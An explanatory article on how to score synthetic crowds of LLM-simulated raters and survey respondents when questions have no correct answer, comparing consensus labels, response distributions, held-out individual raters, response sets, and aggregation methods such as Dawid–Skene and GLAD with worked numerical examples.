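# Judging a synthetic crowd when no answer is correct: consensus, decision distributions and held-out human ratings as gold standards

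## What a synthetic crowd is and what it can be compared with

A synthetic crowd is a set of model-generated participants whose answers stand in for those of people. To build one, an operator puts the same question many times to a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each prompt may describe a different person, such as a retired teacher in Ohio or a student who cares about cycle paths. The operator then collects the answers and usually combines them, as a pollster would. Researchers and firms also use the terms "silicon samples" and "digital populations", and "digital twins" when each simulated participant copies one actual person.

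Lin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *CrowdLLM*, give the usual reasons for building such a crowd: recruiting people is slow and expensive, and involving them raises privacy and confidentiality concerns. One use is data labelling. AI developers pay online workers to mark thousands of texts as offensive, polite or false, and simulated workers could do this for less. Another use is polling. Pew Research Center describes companies that survey AI instead of the public, and YouGov (2026), itself a polling company, markets digital twins to businesses. Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, spoke with two researchers about focus groups of simulated voters for political campaigns.

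Reports differ on how well this works. Smith (2026), in the Pew report *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, found that synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The simulated respondents also exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal (Smith, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, 2026). Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs got better results. Their simulated shoppers reached about 90% of the reliability of a human survey, judged against 57 surveys on personal-care products with 9,300 human respondents, according to the newsletter Popular AI (*Can AI predict what customers will buy?*, 2026).

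The two findings are hard to compare, partly because the teams used different references. Pew checked the simulated answers against high-quality opinion polls, while the Colgate figure expresses performance as a fraction of what a human survey achieves. A synthetic crowd is always scored against some reference, and when a question has no correct answer, the choice of reference determines much of the result.

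### Questions with and without a correct answer

Some questions have a correct answer that nobody at hand knows. A patient either has a tumour or does not, whatever the radiologists reading the scan think, and Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, note that a biopsy, surgery or long-term follow-up eventually shows who was right. Sometimes the check is too expensive or comes too late. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) covers information that an asker could obtain only with great effort or expense, and events that a respondent once saw and nobody can observe again. In all these cases, human answers are evidence about a fact. A synthetic crowd that disagreed with the radiologists could be more accurate than they are, so agreement with people is at best a proxy for accuracy.

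Other answers do not exist yet when the question is asked. A forecast, for example, can be checked only after the event. Verasight, a firm that sells surveys of real people, ran such a test on 14 US Senate races in November 2026. According to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, the synthetic polls missed the two-party margin by 8.3 points, against 6.4 for averages of ordinary polls from the same day. (Both figures are root-mean-square errors, which weight large misses more heavily than small ones.) Fourteen races is a small sample and the firm has a commercial interest in the outcome, but the election results supplied the reference, so nobody had to decide whose opinion counted as the truth.

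Some questions have no answer beyond the ones people give, such as how funny a joke is, how offensive a comment is, how many stars a shampoo deserves or which park a city should pay for. No biopsy or election result can settle them. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) draw the same distinction in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, which studies how to reward people for honest answers. They note that later events can verify some reports, while for others the truth is hard to reach or does not exist.

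The wording of a question matters more here than its subject. The Colgate surveys asked people how willing they would be to buy a product, and the only possible answer is what they say. Whether the product will sell is a different question, which sales figures can answer, and the 90% is not evidence about that. Content moderation questions may or may not have a correct answer independent of the raters, as Resnick and colleagues point out. A platform may hold that its written policy fixes the right decision for every post, so disagreement among raters shows only that the post is hard to judge. Or it may hold that a post is somewhat dehumanizing if 60% of raters find it so and very dehumanizing if 90% do.

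### One comment, ten people

An item is one thing to judge: a question, a text, a product or a proposal. A rater is a person who answers an item. Researchers also call raters workers, annotators, voters or respondents. An item's response distribution, *p*, is the share of people in the whole population of interest who would give each possible answer. Researchers don't observe *p*, so they estimate it with *p̂*, the share of each answer in a sample of *n* raters. The distribution of the synthetic crowd's answers to the item is *q*. An aggregation function, *h*, turns a set of answers into a single one, for instance by taking the mean or the most frequent answer.

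A response distribution is specific to a population as well as to an item. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) insist that any claim that a model represents human preferences must state whose preferences define success. A national average and the figure for one age group are different targets even when both come from the same survey.

Suppose ten people read an online comment. Six call it offensive and four do not, so *n* is 10 and *p̂* is 60/40. No simulated participant has learned from these answers. What should a synthetic crowd's answers to the same comment look like?

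If *h* is majority vote, it reduces the ten answers to the consensus label "offensive". The synthetic crowd passes if its own majority label is also "offensive", and the comparison leaves out the four dissenting answers.

One can instead compare *q* with the whole 60/40 split. A common measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* describes a related project at the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) that tests whether models reproduce the spread of opinion in a group, including minority and dissenting views, and not only its typical answer.

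One can also try to predict the answers of a single held-out rater, someone whose answers played no part in building, tuning or selecting the synthetic crowd. Any of the ten can serve as the held-out rater, and the test is whether a simulated answer matches that person's. Builders of digital twins use a variant of this test in which they give the model some of a person's answers and test it on others from the same person. Toubia (2025) cites two such efforts, one with twins of more than 1,000 people and one with twins of more than 2,000.

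The table shows the results of all these tests for three imaginary crowds of ten simulated participants. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen simulated answer matches the answer of a randomly chosen person among the ten people.

| Simulated answers (offensive / not) | Majority label | Total variation distance from 60/40 | Chance of matching one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | same as the human one | 0.40 | 60% |
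| 6 / 4 | same as the human one | 0 | 52% |
| 4 / 6 | different | 0.20 | 48% |

The ranking of the three crowds depends on the reference, even without sampling error or bias. The unanimous crowd has the right majority and the best chance of matching a person, but its distribution is the furthest from the human one, further even than that of the 4/6 crowd, which gets the label wrong. The crowd that exactly reproduces the human split matches individuals less often than the unanimous crowd, because a simulated dissenter is usually compared with a person from the majority.

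### How CrowdLLM builds its participants

The CrowdLLM system involves nearly all of these choices. Lin and colleagues released it in December 2025, and the paper, *CrowdLLM*, has since appeared in a journal of INFORMS, the American operations research society. The system addresses a familiar weakness of language models, which tend to repeat the same common-sense answer even when the prompt describes different people or the operator increases the randomness of the output. CrowdLLM uses the language model to produce one sensible answer per item and a second, much smaller model to add variety.

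For each item, the system prompts the language model eight times and combines the answers. In most of the experiments the model is Gemma 3, an open-weight Google model with 12 billion parameters. Lin and colleagues call the combined answer the "reference decision", although it comes from the model and not from people, unlike the references described above. They set the model's randomness to zero, so the eight answers should hardly differ.

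Next, a profile generator draws a profile for each simulated participant. In the offensiveness study a profile consists of gender, age, race, occupation and education. A small neural network, the belief generator, takes the profile and the text of the item and draws a random deviation from a normal distribution whose mean and spread depend on both. In its simplest form the participant's answer is then a sum:

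answer = reference decision + deviation for this profile and item + noise

If the language model rates a comment 3 on a five-point scale, one participant may give a rating near 2 and another near 4. Participants also skip some items at random, because real workers skip items too. If the task requires a single answer, an aggregation function then combines the participants' answers.

Training changes only the small components, not the language model itself. One term of the training objective penalizes the gap between each simulated participant's answer and the answer of the real person with the same profile. A second term, standard for networks of this type, keeps the deviations close to a simple distribution and makes them carry information about the item. Adding simulated participants improved the collective answer when Lin and colleagues varied the profiles, but not when they gave all participants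 the same one.

Human answers are thus used both to teach the synthetic crowd and to judge how well it matches people. To keep these uses separate, Lin and colleagues set aside about a fifth of the human data in each study, splitting it by worker, product or ballot.

### Labels, star ratings and votes

The first of the three case studies concerns labelling and uses a dataset by Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*. They had 262 people, recruited to match the US population in sex, age and race, rate the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 ("not offensive at all") to 5 ("very offensive"), which gave 13,036 ratings. Another 459 people answered 1,000 reading-comprehension questions by highlighting text in a passage, and also reported how difficult each question was. The reading questions come with an answer key, so Pei and Jurgens could mark the highlighted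 answers right or wrong. CrowdLLM has to reproduce the difficulty ratings, for which no key exists. (Even the key has its limits. Among 50 answers that did not fully match it, Pei and Jurgens found eight where the crowd was right and the key was wrong.)

The second case study uses Amazon ratings of 448 beauty products with 20 to 30 reviewers each, and 629 musical instruments and accessories with exactly 20 each. The synthetic crowd should produce the distribution of a product's ratings from the information about that product.

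The third is a vote on how to spend public money in Zurich, held as an online experiment rather than a city ballot. In it, 180 university students chose among 24 urban projects for a budget of 60,000 Swiss francs (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Voting*). Lin and colleagues use the version in which each voter picks five projects, and compare how many votes each project receives from people and from simulated voters.

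Yang and colleagues had already built a synthetic crowd for the same vote, with 180 simulated voters running on GPT-4 Turbo or LLaMA-2, and they compared it with the students in three ways. They ranked the projects by total votes in each group and correlated the two rankings. They also measured how far a simulated voter's five picks overlapped with a student's, and how much voters within each group differed from one another. The last measure is a weaker test than matching a response distribution, because simulated voters can disagree with one another as much as students do and still favour other projects.

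Judgements of comments, products and budget votes have no correct answer to be checked against. For problems of this kind, Lin and colleagues accept either the human workers' consensus or the distribution of their decisions as a "gold standard", meaning a reference that evaluators treat as authoritative. For the consensus, they report the error of the aggregated answer, using several aggregation rules in the labelling study. For the distribution, they report the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far, on average, the simulated answers would have to move along the scale to match the human ones.

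Their mathematical analysis narrows the choice again by defining the ideal answer to an item as the mean response of the whole target population. Nobody can observe that mean, so the analysis replaces it with the average response of the people in the sample. Since each of those people answers only once and somewhat erratically, the analysis uses the plain average of their single answers and calls it the "ground truth". For the ten readers of the comment, with "offensive" coded as 1 and "not" as 0, the ground truth would be 0.6, a value that none of them gave.

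The word "or" in that sentence leaves open which reference is justified for which use. A moderator who must delete the comment or leave it up needs one decision. A pollster wants to know that four in ten people disagree. A company that plans to replace its next human rater with a simulated one needs to know how well the simulation predicts a new person's answers. The same ten answers can serve all three, but as different references, and which crowd comes out best depends on the reference.

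## Whether human disagreement is error, opinion or an unclear question

Four of the ten people who read the comment did not call it offensive. They may have read too fast and missed an insult, or they may have understood the comment and not minded it. They may also have been unsure, because the question did not make clear how rude a remark must be to count as offensive or because they could not tell whom the comment was aimed at, but they had to tick one box anyway.

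An evaluator has to decide which of these readings is right before choosing a reference, and the six-to-four count cannot settle it because it is the same under all three. If the four were careless, a synthetic crowd that reproduces their answers copies their mistakes. If they meant what they said, a crowd that always gives the majority answer leaves out 40% of the population. If they were unsure, their answers partly reflect how people guess when a form allows only one answer, and there is little reason for a crowd to imitate that.

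### Objectivity and equanimity

Resnick and colleagues start from the task instead of the raters. They ask whether each item has a correct answer, even one that nobody can see, and call this property objectivity. They also ask whether a mistake does the same harm on an obvious item as on a borderline one, and call that equanimity. The answers lead to a recommended reference:

| Is there a hidden truth? | Do all mistakes cost the same? | Does the evaluator have true labels? | Recommended reference |
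|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | None exist | Individual raters, with the scores averaged |
| Yes | No | Either | Individual raters, as a practical compromise |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The true labels |
| Yes | Yes | No | No method has a theoretical justification |

Equanimity depends on whose losses count. For a patient, a missed tumour is equally bad whether most radiologists would have spotted it or only a few. For the hospital, missing a tumour that 90% of radiologists would have caught may be worse than missing one that 60% would have caught, because it brings more legal and reputational trouble. The same scans and the same radiologists can therefore belong in different rows of the table.

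Two formulas express the two views of what a good answer is worth. Resnick and colleagues write about classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, but a synthetic crowd fits the description, with either its majority label or its distribution *q* as the output. Call the output for item *i* *cᵢ*, the share of people who would give answer *a* *pᵢ(a)*, and the hidden truth, if there is one, *gᵢ*. Then:

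subjective utility = sum over all items *i* and answers *a* of *pᵢ(a)* × Score(*cᵢ*, *a*)

objective utility = sum over all items *i* of Score(*cᵢ*, *gᵢ*)

The score can be any measure that works item by item, such as 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. With this 1-or-0 score, an item's subjective utility is the chance that a randomly chosen person agrees with the output. The objective formula does not contain *p*, because it depends on whether the tumour is present, however many people see it.

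### Tumours, jokes and forum posts

Suppose two scans both show a tumour. Nine in ten radiologists see the first tumour and six in ten see the second. System A finds only the first and system B only the second. Each gives one correct answer, so their objective utilities are equal. Subjective utility adds up the share of radiologists who agree with each answer. A gets 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3, because 40% of radiologists also miss the second tumour, and B gets 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. A patient has no reason to prefer either system, but a hospital worried about lawsuits would choose A.

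Now suppose the items are jokes, and 90% of an audience finds the first one funny and 60% the second. System A labels only the first as funny, and system B only the second. The subjective utilities are again 1.3 and 0.7, but this time there is no other figure to compare them with, because how funny a joke is depends only on whether the audience finds it funny.

Resnick and colleagues leave open how to treat disagreement in content moderation. An evaluator can treat it as error, as with the scans, or as opinion, as with the jokes. The choice depends on whether a forum's rules are meant to fix an answer for every post or to express what its members will tolerate, and collecting more ratings won't settle that.

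The compromise in the second row of the table can score a correct answer below a wrong one. If only 30% of radiologists see the tumour on a third scan, a system that finds it earns a subjective utility of 0.3 and one that misses it earns 0.7. Resnick and colleagues recommend the subjective formula here mainly because an evaluator can compute it from ratings alone, and they accept that other formulas could penalise obvious mistakes more heavily. The formula is a poor choice for a synthetic crowd that is supposed to outperform people on hard cases, because the score falls every time the crowd is right and most people are wrong.

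The subjective formula includes a moral choice even where there is no hidden truth. Resnick and colleagues average over the population, following Jeremy Bentham's utilitarian principle, so everyone's reaction has the same weight. Suppose two of ten readers belong to the group that a comment insults, and only those two find it offensive. A crowd that answers "not offensive" scores 0.8. The formula counts the two readers' view as valid but gives it a fifth of the weight, which a platform that wants to protect minorities may find too little.

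### A hidden truth and no true labels

The last row of the table is a problem for evaluators who have no true labels and use the majority vote of a panel of raters instead. Resnick and colleagues prove that no finite number of raters makes this substitution safe.

When raters make mistakes, a system's absolute score is the first measure to become inaccurate. Even a perfect system scores below 100% against any finite panel of fallible raters, because the panel's majority is sometimes wrong. In one simulated case, raters err on 20% of positive items and 30% of negative ones. A system that is right 99% of the time then agrees with a single rater on only 74% of items, and with the majority of five raters on 88%. With the most reliable raters in the simulations, agreement with a single rater is still only 94%.

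To correct the score, an evaluator would have to know both how often the raters err and whether the system makes the same mistakes. Suppose the human labels are right on 90% of items. A perfect system then agrees with them 90% of the time. So does a system that repeats every human mistake and adds as many of its own, although it is right on only 80% of items. A language model learns from human writing and may well have absorbed common misconceptions, so a synthetic crowd could realistically share the human raters' mistakes.

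The panel may not even rank two systems correctly. Resnick and colleagues show this with an example containing three kinds of item. A fifth of the items are clear positives, which 96% of raters recognise. Two fifths are negatives, which 10% of raters mistake for positives. Two fifths are hard positives, which only 54% recognise. The better system is right on 90% of the clear positives, 60% of the negatives and 80% of the hard positives, and the worse one is right on 60%, 80% and 50%.

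| Scored against | Better system | Worse system |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.740 | 0.640 |
| One rater | 0.6152 | 0.6144 |
| Majority of three raters | 0.6314 | 0.6331 |

A single rater ranks the two systems correctly, but a majority vote of three raters ranks them incorrectly. Voting raises the accuracy of the human labels from 90% to 97% on the negatives, where the worse system is stronger, but only from 54% to 56% on the hard positives, where the better system gains its lead. By the same calculation, five raters also get the order wrong and seven get it right, but an evaluator without true labels cannot tell that seven are enough.

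The reversal is less than two tenths of a percentage point. In a second counterexample, which scores probabilities instead of plain labels, one rater and three raters disagree only if one system's accuracy on positive items lies between about 95.9% and 96.1%. The theorem therefore shows that panels can mislead, but not that they usually do. The near-tie in the table seems the more serious problem, because two systems ten points apart in accuracy get almost identical scores with every small panel.

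Resnick and colleagues think this situation is rare, because a truth that exists can usually be observed eventually, and because obvious mistakes and borderline ones seldom do equal harm. Both points are reasonable, but there are exceptions, such as the events mentioned in the previous section that a witness once saw and nobody can observe again. If a synthetic crowd judges what happened in such a case, other people's ratings cannot confirm that its judgment is correct.

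### When a rater would accept more than one answer

In both formulas, each person has one answer per item, which is either that person's opinion or a fallible reading of the truth. Neither formula can represent a reader who thinks "offensive" and "not offensive" are both reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) bases its analysis on such readers. It studies "LLM-as-a-judge" systems, in which a language model grades the output of other AI systems in place of human raters, and it calls an item indeterminate if more than one rating is correct.

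The workshop paper *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* describes two ways an item can be indeterminate. It is ambiguous if it lacks context the rater needs, such as whether a remark is banter between friends, and vague if the concept being rated lacks a clear definition, as "stereotype" often does.

Most rating tasks use forced choice, meaning that the rater must pick exactly one option. The alternative is to ask for a response set, all the options that the rater thinks could reasonably apply. Guerdan and colleagues describe how a forced-choice answer comes about in three steps. A rater first interprets the item and arrives at the set of options that he or she would consistently endorse after careful thought. Lapses may then change that set, for example if the rater overlooks an option. Finally, the rater picks one option from whatever remains. For a whole population,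 the steps multiply:

**O** = **F** × **E** × **θ***

Here **θ*** lists the share of people who hold each response set. The matrix **E** gives the probability that a lapse turns one set into another, the matrix **F** gives the probability that someone with a given set picks each option from it, and **O** is the resulting distribution of forced-choice answers. The model can therefore represent all three readings of the four dissenters, with differences of opinion in **θ***, carelessness in **E**, and guessing caused by an unclear question in **F**.

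An evaluator usually sees only **O**, which does not determine **θ***. If nobody answers by mistake, and people who accept both answers split evenly when they have to choose, each row below describes ten readers who would produce the same 6/4 result.

| Accept only "offensive" | Accept only "not offensive" | Accept both | Forced choice | Find "offensive" acceptable | Find "not offensive" acceptable |
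|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 / 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 / 4 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 | 6 / 4 | 10 | 8 |

In the first row, the readers are split into two camps. In the last row, nobody rules out "offensive" and eight of the ten would accept either answer. Asking ten thousand people would measure the 60/40 split more precisely but wouldn't reveal which row is true. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in general, forced-choice answers identify the response sets only if the task is fully specified, meaning that every possible state of mind has its own option. We can fully specify a yes/no question by adding "maybe" and telling readers to choose it whenever both "yes" and "no" seem reasonable.

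The rows can lead to different decisions. If a platform removes a comment when at least 70% of people think it could reasonably count as offensive, it would keep the comment in the first row and remove it in the other two. Guerdan and colleagues want the user of the ratings to set this threshold, because otherwise the decision depends, without anyone noticing, on how raters who had to break a tie usually chose.

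Synthetic crowds are vulnerable to the same problem. Suppose the human readers are those in the second row. A simulated crowd with the same response sets, but which tends to answer "not offensive" when in doubt, would split 4/6 and fail a majority test. A simulated crowd like the first row, where nobody is in doubt, would reproduce the 6/4 split exactly but give the wrong number of people who find each answer acceptable.

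### What happens when evaluators choose a model

To test whether this matters in practice, Guerdan and colleagues set up 11 rating tasks, including the toxicity of online comments, the fluency of summaries and whether one sentence follows from another. They asked each commercial model about each item ten times, so each model was in effect a small synthetic crowd of identical participants. They then imagined an evaluator who picks the model that agrees best with people and uses it either to filter unwanted content or to estimate how common such content is. They measured how much worse the chosen model performs at that job than the best available model.

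Guerdan and colleagues estimated how often a model that chose the negative option when forced to pick one would also have accepted the positive option. For the fluency of summaries, this probability ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across models. Two models can therefore judge a set of summaries similarly and still give different forced-choice answers.

In the final version of their study, which covers nine models, Guerdan and colleagues report that validation with forced-choice ratings selected models that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. The size of the loss depended on the agreement measure. Measures that compare only the most common answer did badly even when few of the people who chose the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. Measures that compare the full forced-choice distributions did better, and one stayed close to the response-set method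 until that share reached roughly 20 to 30%.

The toxicity task uses Civil Comments, a dataset of reader comments from news sites. In an earlier version of the study, which compared eight models, Mistral Small ranked first on that task by response sets but seventh by forced choice, which put Claude 3.5 Sonnet first. Guerdan and colleagues report in their software documentation that, in an example from the final version, o3-mini is the best judge but ranks fourth by forced choice. Rankings can reverse even if people's answers hide no uncertainty, as long as the models' answers do. Under that assumption, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one measure for the fluency task, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points to the error.

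A better statistic for forced-choice data only partly helps. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) examined 21 judge models over about 541,000 judgements and criticised the usual practice of counting exact matches, which does not correct for chance. If people rate 90% of comments harmless, a model that calls every comment harmless matches them 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha correct for chance, but they use the same forced choices, and Guerdan and colleagues found them unreliable too when raters had doubts.

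There are good reasons to doubt that 31% is a typical loss. The human datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how many people would have accepted a second option. They tried a range of values taken from the models' behaviour, held each value constant across all items in a task, and allowed doubt in only one direction, so that someone who chose "not toxic" might also have accepted "toxic", but never the reverse. They also defined success at the final job in terms of response sets, which favours selection methods based on them. For Civil Comments they deliberately sampled comments with low agreement among raters, where a single rating is more likely to contradict the majority view. An ordinary stream of comments contains many easier cases. The theorem about forced choice does not depend on any of this, but how much damage forced choice does in a real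 project will remain uncertain until someone collects both forced choices and response sets from the same people.

In the experiments, about 100 paired answers, in which a person gives both a forced choice and a response set, were enough to recover most of the benefit. The advice for evaluators who have only forced choices has changed. The earlier version recommends Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that depends on which one comes first, while the software documentation recommends the symmetrical Jensen–Shannon divergence. These evaluators would benefit from checking whether the ranking of models changes with the measure.

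Careless human ratings did less harm in Guerdan and colleagues' synthetic experiments, where they hardly affected how well the response-set measure ranked the judges. But these judges were artificial, created by adding random disturbances to the human response sets, so the disturbances were unrelated to the human errors. The accompanying proof shows that the ranking can flip if the errors pull the human data towards the worse judge. For example, if hurried raters and one of the models both miss sarcasm, the careless ratings make that model look good. Shared mistakes of this kind also prevent Resnick and colleagues from correcting a score against a panel.

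The model also assumes that, for a given item and response set, all raters are equally prone to lapses and break ties in the same way. A cautious rater who always chooses "offensive" when in doubt does not fit this assumption. Response sets also don't suit every scale. Five options allow 31 different sets, too many to estimate from a handful of raters, and Guerdan and colleagues reduced the five-point ratings of summaries to a yes or no. CrowdLLM learned from offensiveness ratings that also use a five-point scale.

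### What evidence can separate the readings

Disagreement on real tasks is seldom all error, all opinion or all the result of an unclear question. Of the four dissenters, one may have misread the comment, two may have seen no harm in it and one may have been unable to decide. CrowdLLM's formula partly allows for this mixture because it adds two terms to the language model's answer, a deviation for the participant's profile and random noise. One could treat the deviation as opinion and the noise as error. But if each worker rates a comment once, a rating one point below the average could be either, and how it is divided between the two terms depends on the model's assumptions.

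Asking the same people again would help distinguish firm opinions from guesses. Suppose ten readers split 6/4 on whether a comment is offensive. If they all hold firm views, everyone will repeat their first answer. If they are all guessing, with a 60% chance of saying "offensive" each time, only 52% will repeat it on average (0.6² + 0.4²). A repeat rate of 76% would fit a population in which half the people have firm views and half are guessing.

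Repeating a question does not show why a rater's answer changed. The rater may have made a mistake, or may have found both answers reasonable and chosen differently the second time. A response-set question, which lets raters tick every answer they find reasonable, can distinguish these cases because an undecided rater should tick both answers each time. A stable answer may also be an error rather than an opinion, since a radiologist who has never learned to recognise a certain kind of tumour will miss it every time.

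Repeated answers from simulated participants need a separate check. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found in *Rating Roulette* that judge models give inconsistent scores when they rate the same material again. A synthetic crowd may therefore show a convincing amount of disagreement that comes from the model's instability, not from the people it imitates.

Stable differences between groups are better evidence of opinion, since random mistakes would not line up with age or politics. Resnick and colleagues give the example of liberal and conservative raters who consistently apply different standards when judging the tone of political writing. If the task has no correct answer, averaging their ratings into one label discards a real difference between the groups. But a group can also share an error. Raters who do not know a dialect may all misread a speaker's friendly phrase as an insult.

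An evaluator can test whether the question was unclear by adding the missing context, defining the term and asking a new sample of people. If the split moves from 60/40 to 90/10, much of the original disagreement probably came from the question. Guerdan and colleagues expect such revisions to reduce indeterminacy but seldom to remove it for properties such as helpfulness or relevance. A definition can also produce agreement without changing anyone's mind. If the new instructions say that only slurs count as offensive, people who object to other insults will still label them "not offensive". The evaluator then has a more consistent reference for a narrower question, and has to decide whether the synthetic crowd should answer that question or the original one.

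## The human consensus as the reference

Researchers typically score language models against a consensus label, usually a majority vote, as Omar, Dror and colleagues note in *ALTRA-TEST* (2026). The rule that produces the label affects the score, sometimes enough to change which crowd scores highest.

Suppose seven people rate how offensive a comment is from 1 to 5, and they answer 1, 1, 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5. Their mean is 2.7, their median is 2 and their most frequent answer is 1. (Researchers call choosing the most frequent answer majority voting even when, as here, no answer gets more than half the votes.) Each of these is closest to the ratings by a different measure. The mean has the smallest total squared distance from them, the median has the smallest total absolute distance, and the most frequent answer matches the most raters. A synthetic crowd that settles on 2 matches the median but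 is 0.7 points below the mean and 1 point above the majority vote.

These rules give every rater the same weight. Two others, Dawid–Skene and GLAD, try to work out whose answers deserve more.

### Dawid–Skene, step by step

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, consider patient records in which several observers record the same fact, some make mistakes, and nobody knows the true answer. One could count each observer's errors if the true answers were known, or weight the observers and infer the answers if the error rates were known. Since neither is known, Dawid and Skene start with a guess and alternate between the two calculations.

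In the table below, five people say whether each of seven comments is offensive. The last three columns show the estimated probability that the comment is "truly" offensive.

| Comment | Ann | Bob | Cem | Dee | Eli | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | 80% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | 80% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | 80% | 95% | 99.8% |
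| 4 | no | no | no | no | yes | 20% | 8% | 2% |
| 5 | no | no | no | yes | no | 20% | 8% | 2% |
| 6 | no | no | yes | no | no | 20% | 8% | 2% |
| 7 | no | no | yes | yes | yes | 60% | 32% | 8% |

The starting probability is simply the share of "yes" votes. Each round then has two steps.

1. Estimate how accurate each rater is, counting every comment in proportion to its current probability. The seven starting probabilities add up to 3.6 offensive comments. Ann said "yes" to comments 1 to 3, which account for 2.4 of them, so she recognises an offensive comment 67% of the time (2.4/3.6). By the same method, she recognises a harmless one 82% of the time. Cem, Dee and Eli each get 67% and 53%.
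2. Use these accuracies to revise the probability for each comment. If comment 7 is offensive, Ann and Bob both missed it and the other three caught it, which has a probability of (1/3)² × (2/3)³, or 0.033. If it is harmless, Ann and Bob were right and the other three were wrong, which has a probability of 0.82² × 0.47³, or about 0.071. The new probability that it is offensive is 0.033/(0.033 + 0.071), or 32%.

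The rounds continue until the numbers stop changing. After a third round, the probability that comment 7 is offensive is below 1%. Three of the five people called it offensive, but the method labels it harmless because Ann and Bob agree with each other on everything, while the other three often disagree among themselves.

The example treats both labels as equally likely beforehand, while the version in *Generative Models for Learning from Crowds* (2017) also estimates how common each label is. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing Quality* (2018) notes that the procedure finds only a locally optimal solution, so the starting point can affect the result. The yes/no version in *SkillAggregation* (2024), for instance, starts from random accuracies between 50% and 100%. The results can also be implausibly certain. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical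 Ratings*, which describes a software package for such models, warns that this way of fitting them often gives error rates of exactly 0 or 1, as it did in Dawid and Skene's own paper. In the example, the estimated error rates for Ann and Bob are approaching 0 after seven comments.

Ann and Bob may agree on the seven items just because they have the same taste. Trusting them would be sensible if the items were X-rays, since two people who keep reaching the same answers about X-rays probably see something real. The model assumes that each item has one true label and that, given this label, raters answer independently. It therefore treats any agreement between two raters as a sign that both perceive the truth, although people with similar politics or of similar age also agree. With opinions, Cem's "error rate" measures only how far his taste differs from Ann and Bob's. Asking more people does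 not help, because as the number of raters grows, the estimated probability that a comment is offensive moves towards 0 or 100%, even if exactly 60% of the population finds it offensive.

### GLAD and the difficulty of an item

GLAD stands for "Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties". Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, designed it for labelling images, and it adds the difficulty of each item to the ability of each rater:

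chance that a rater is right = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

Here α is the rater's ability and β is how easy the item is. A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1, but only 55% of the time when β is 0.1. The fitting procedure again alternates between estimating the labels and estimating everything else.

GLAD works well when each item has a correct answer. In one test, 20 online workers judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs were "Duchenne" smiles, which involve a muscle around the eyes. GLAD's labels matched those of certified experts on 78% of the photographs, compared with 72% for majority voting. In a simulation with labellers of mixed skill, where half the images were hard, the error was 4.5% for GLAD, 8.4% for Dawid–Skene and 11.2% for majority voting.

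For opinions, the extra term makes matters worse in some ways. GLAD cannot represent a comment that clearly insults one group of readers and clearly amuses another, so it treats the split as a sign that the comment is hard to judge. It also allows negative abilities, which Whitehill and colleagues included to catch workers who misunderstand or sabotage the task, and it reverses those workers' answers. It could do the same to a reader whose sense of humour is the opposite of most people's, counting "funny" from that reader as evidence that a joke is not funny.

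### How majority labels distort a score

Majority voting makes no claims about anyone's ability, but it exaggerates how much people agree. Suppose 60% of people would answer "yes" to every item, and a system always says "yes". The system agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. Against majority labels it does better, and its score depends on the size of the panel:

| Raters behind each label | Agreement with "always yes" |
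|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 101 | 98% |

The system and the population are the same in every row. With three raters, "yes" wins if all three say it (0.6³ = 0.216) or if exactly two do (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), so its probability of winning is 0.648. If the items had a correct answer that 60% of people could see, this increase over 0.6 would be welcome, because larger panels would be right more often. If the answers are opinions, the extra agreement does not mean that more people share the system's view. Resnick and colleagues use this case to prove that majority labels give a biased estimate of how well a system serves a population whose judgments are all valid. They prefer individual raters as the reference because of this result.

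Majority labels can also put two systems in the wrong order. Suppose 55% of people say "yes" to each of four items and 5% say "yes" to each of three others. One system always answers "yes" and another always answers "no". The first matches the majority label on four of the seven items and the second on only three, but the second agrees with individual people more often, 66% of the time on average compared with 34%.

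| Scored against | "Always yes" | "Always no" |
|---|---|---|
| A randomly chosen person | 34% | 66% |
| The majority of the whole population | 57% | 43% |

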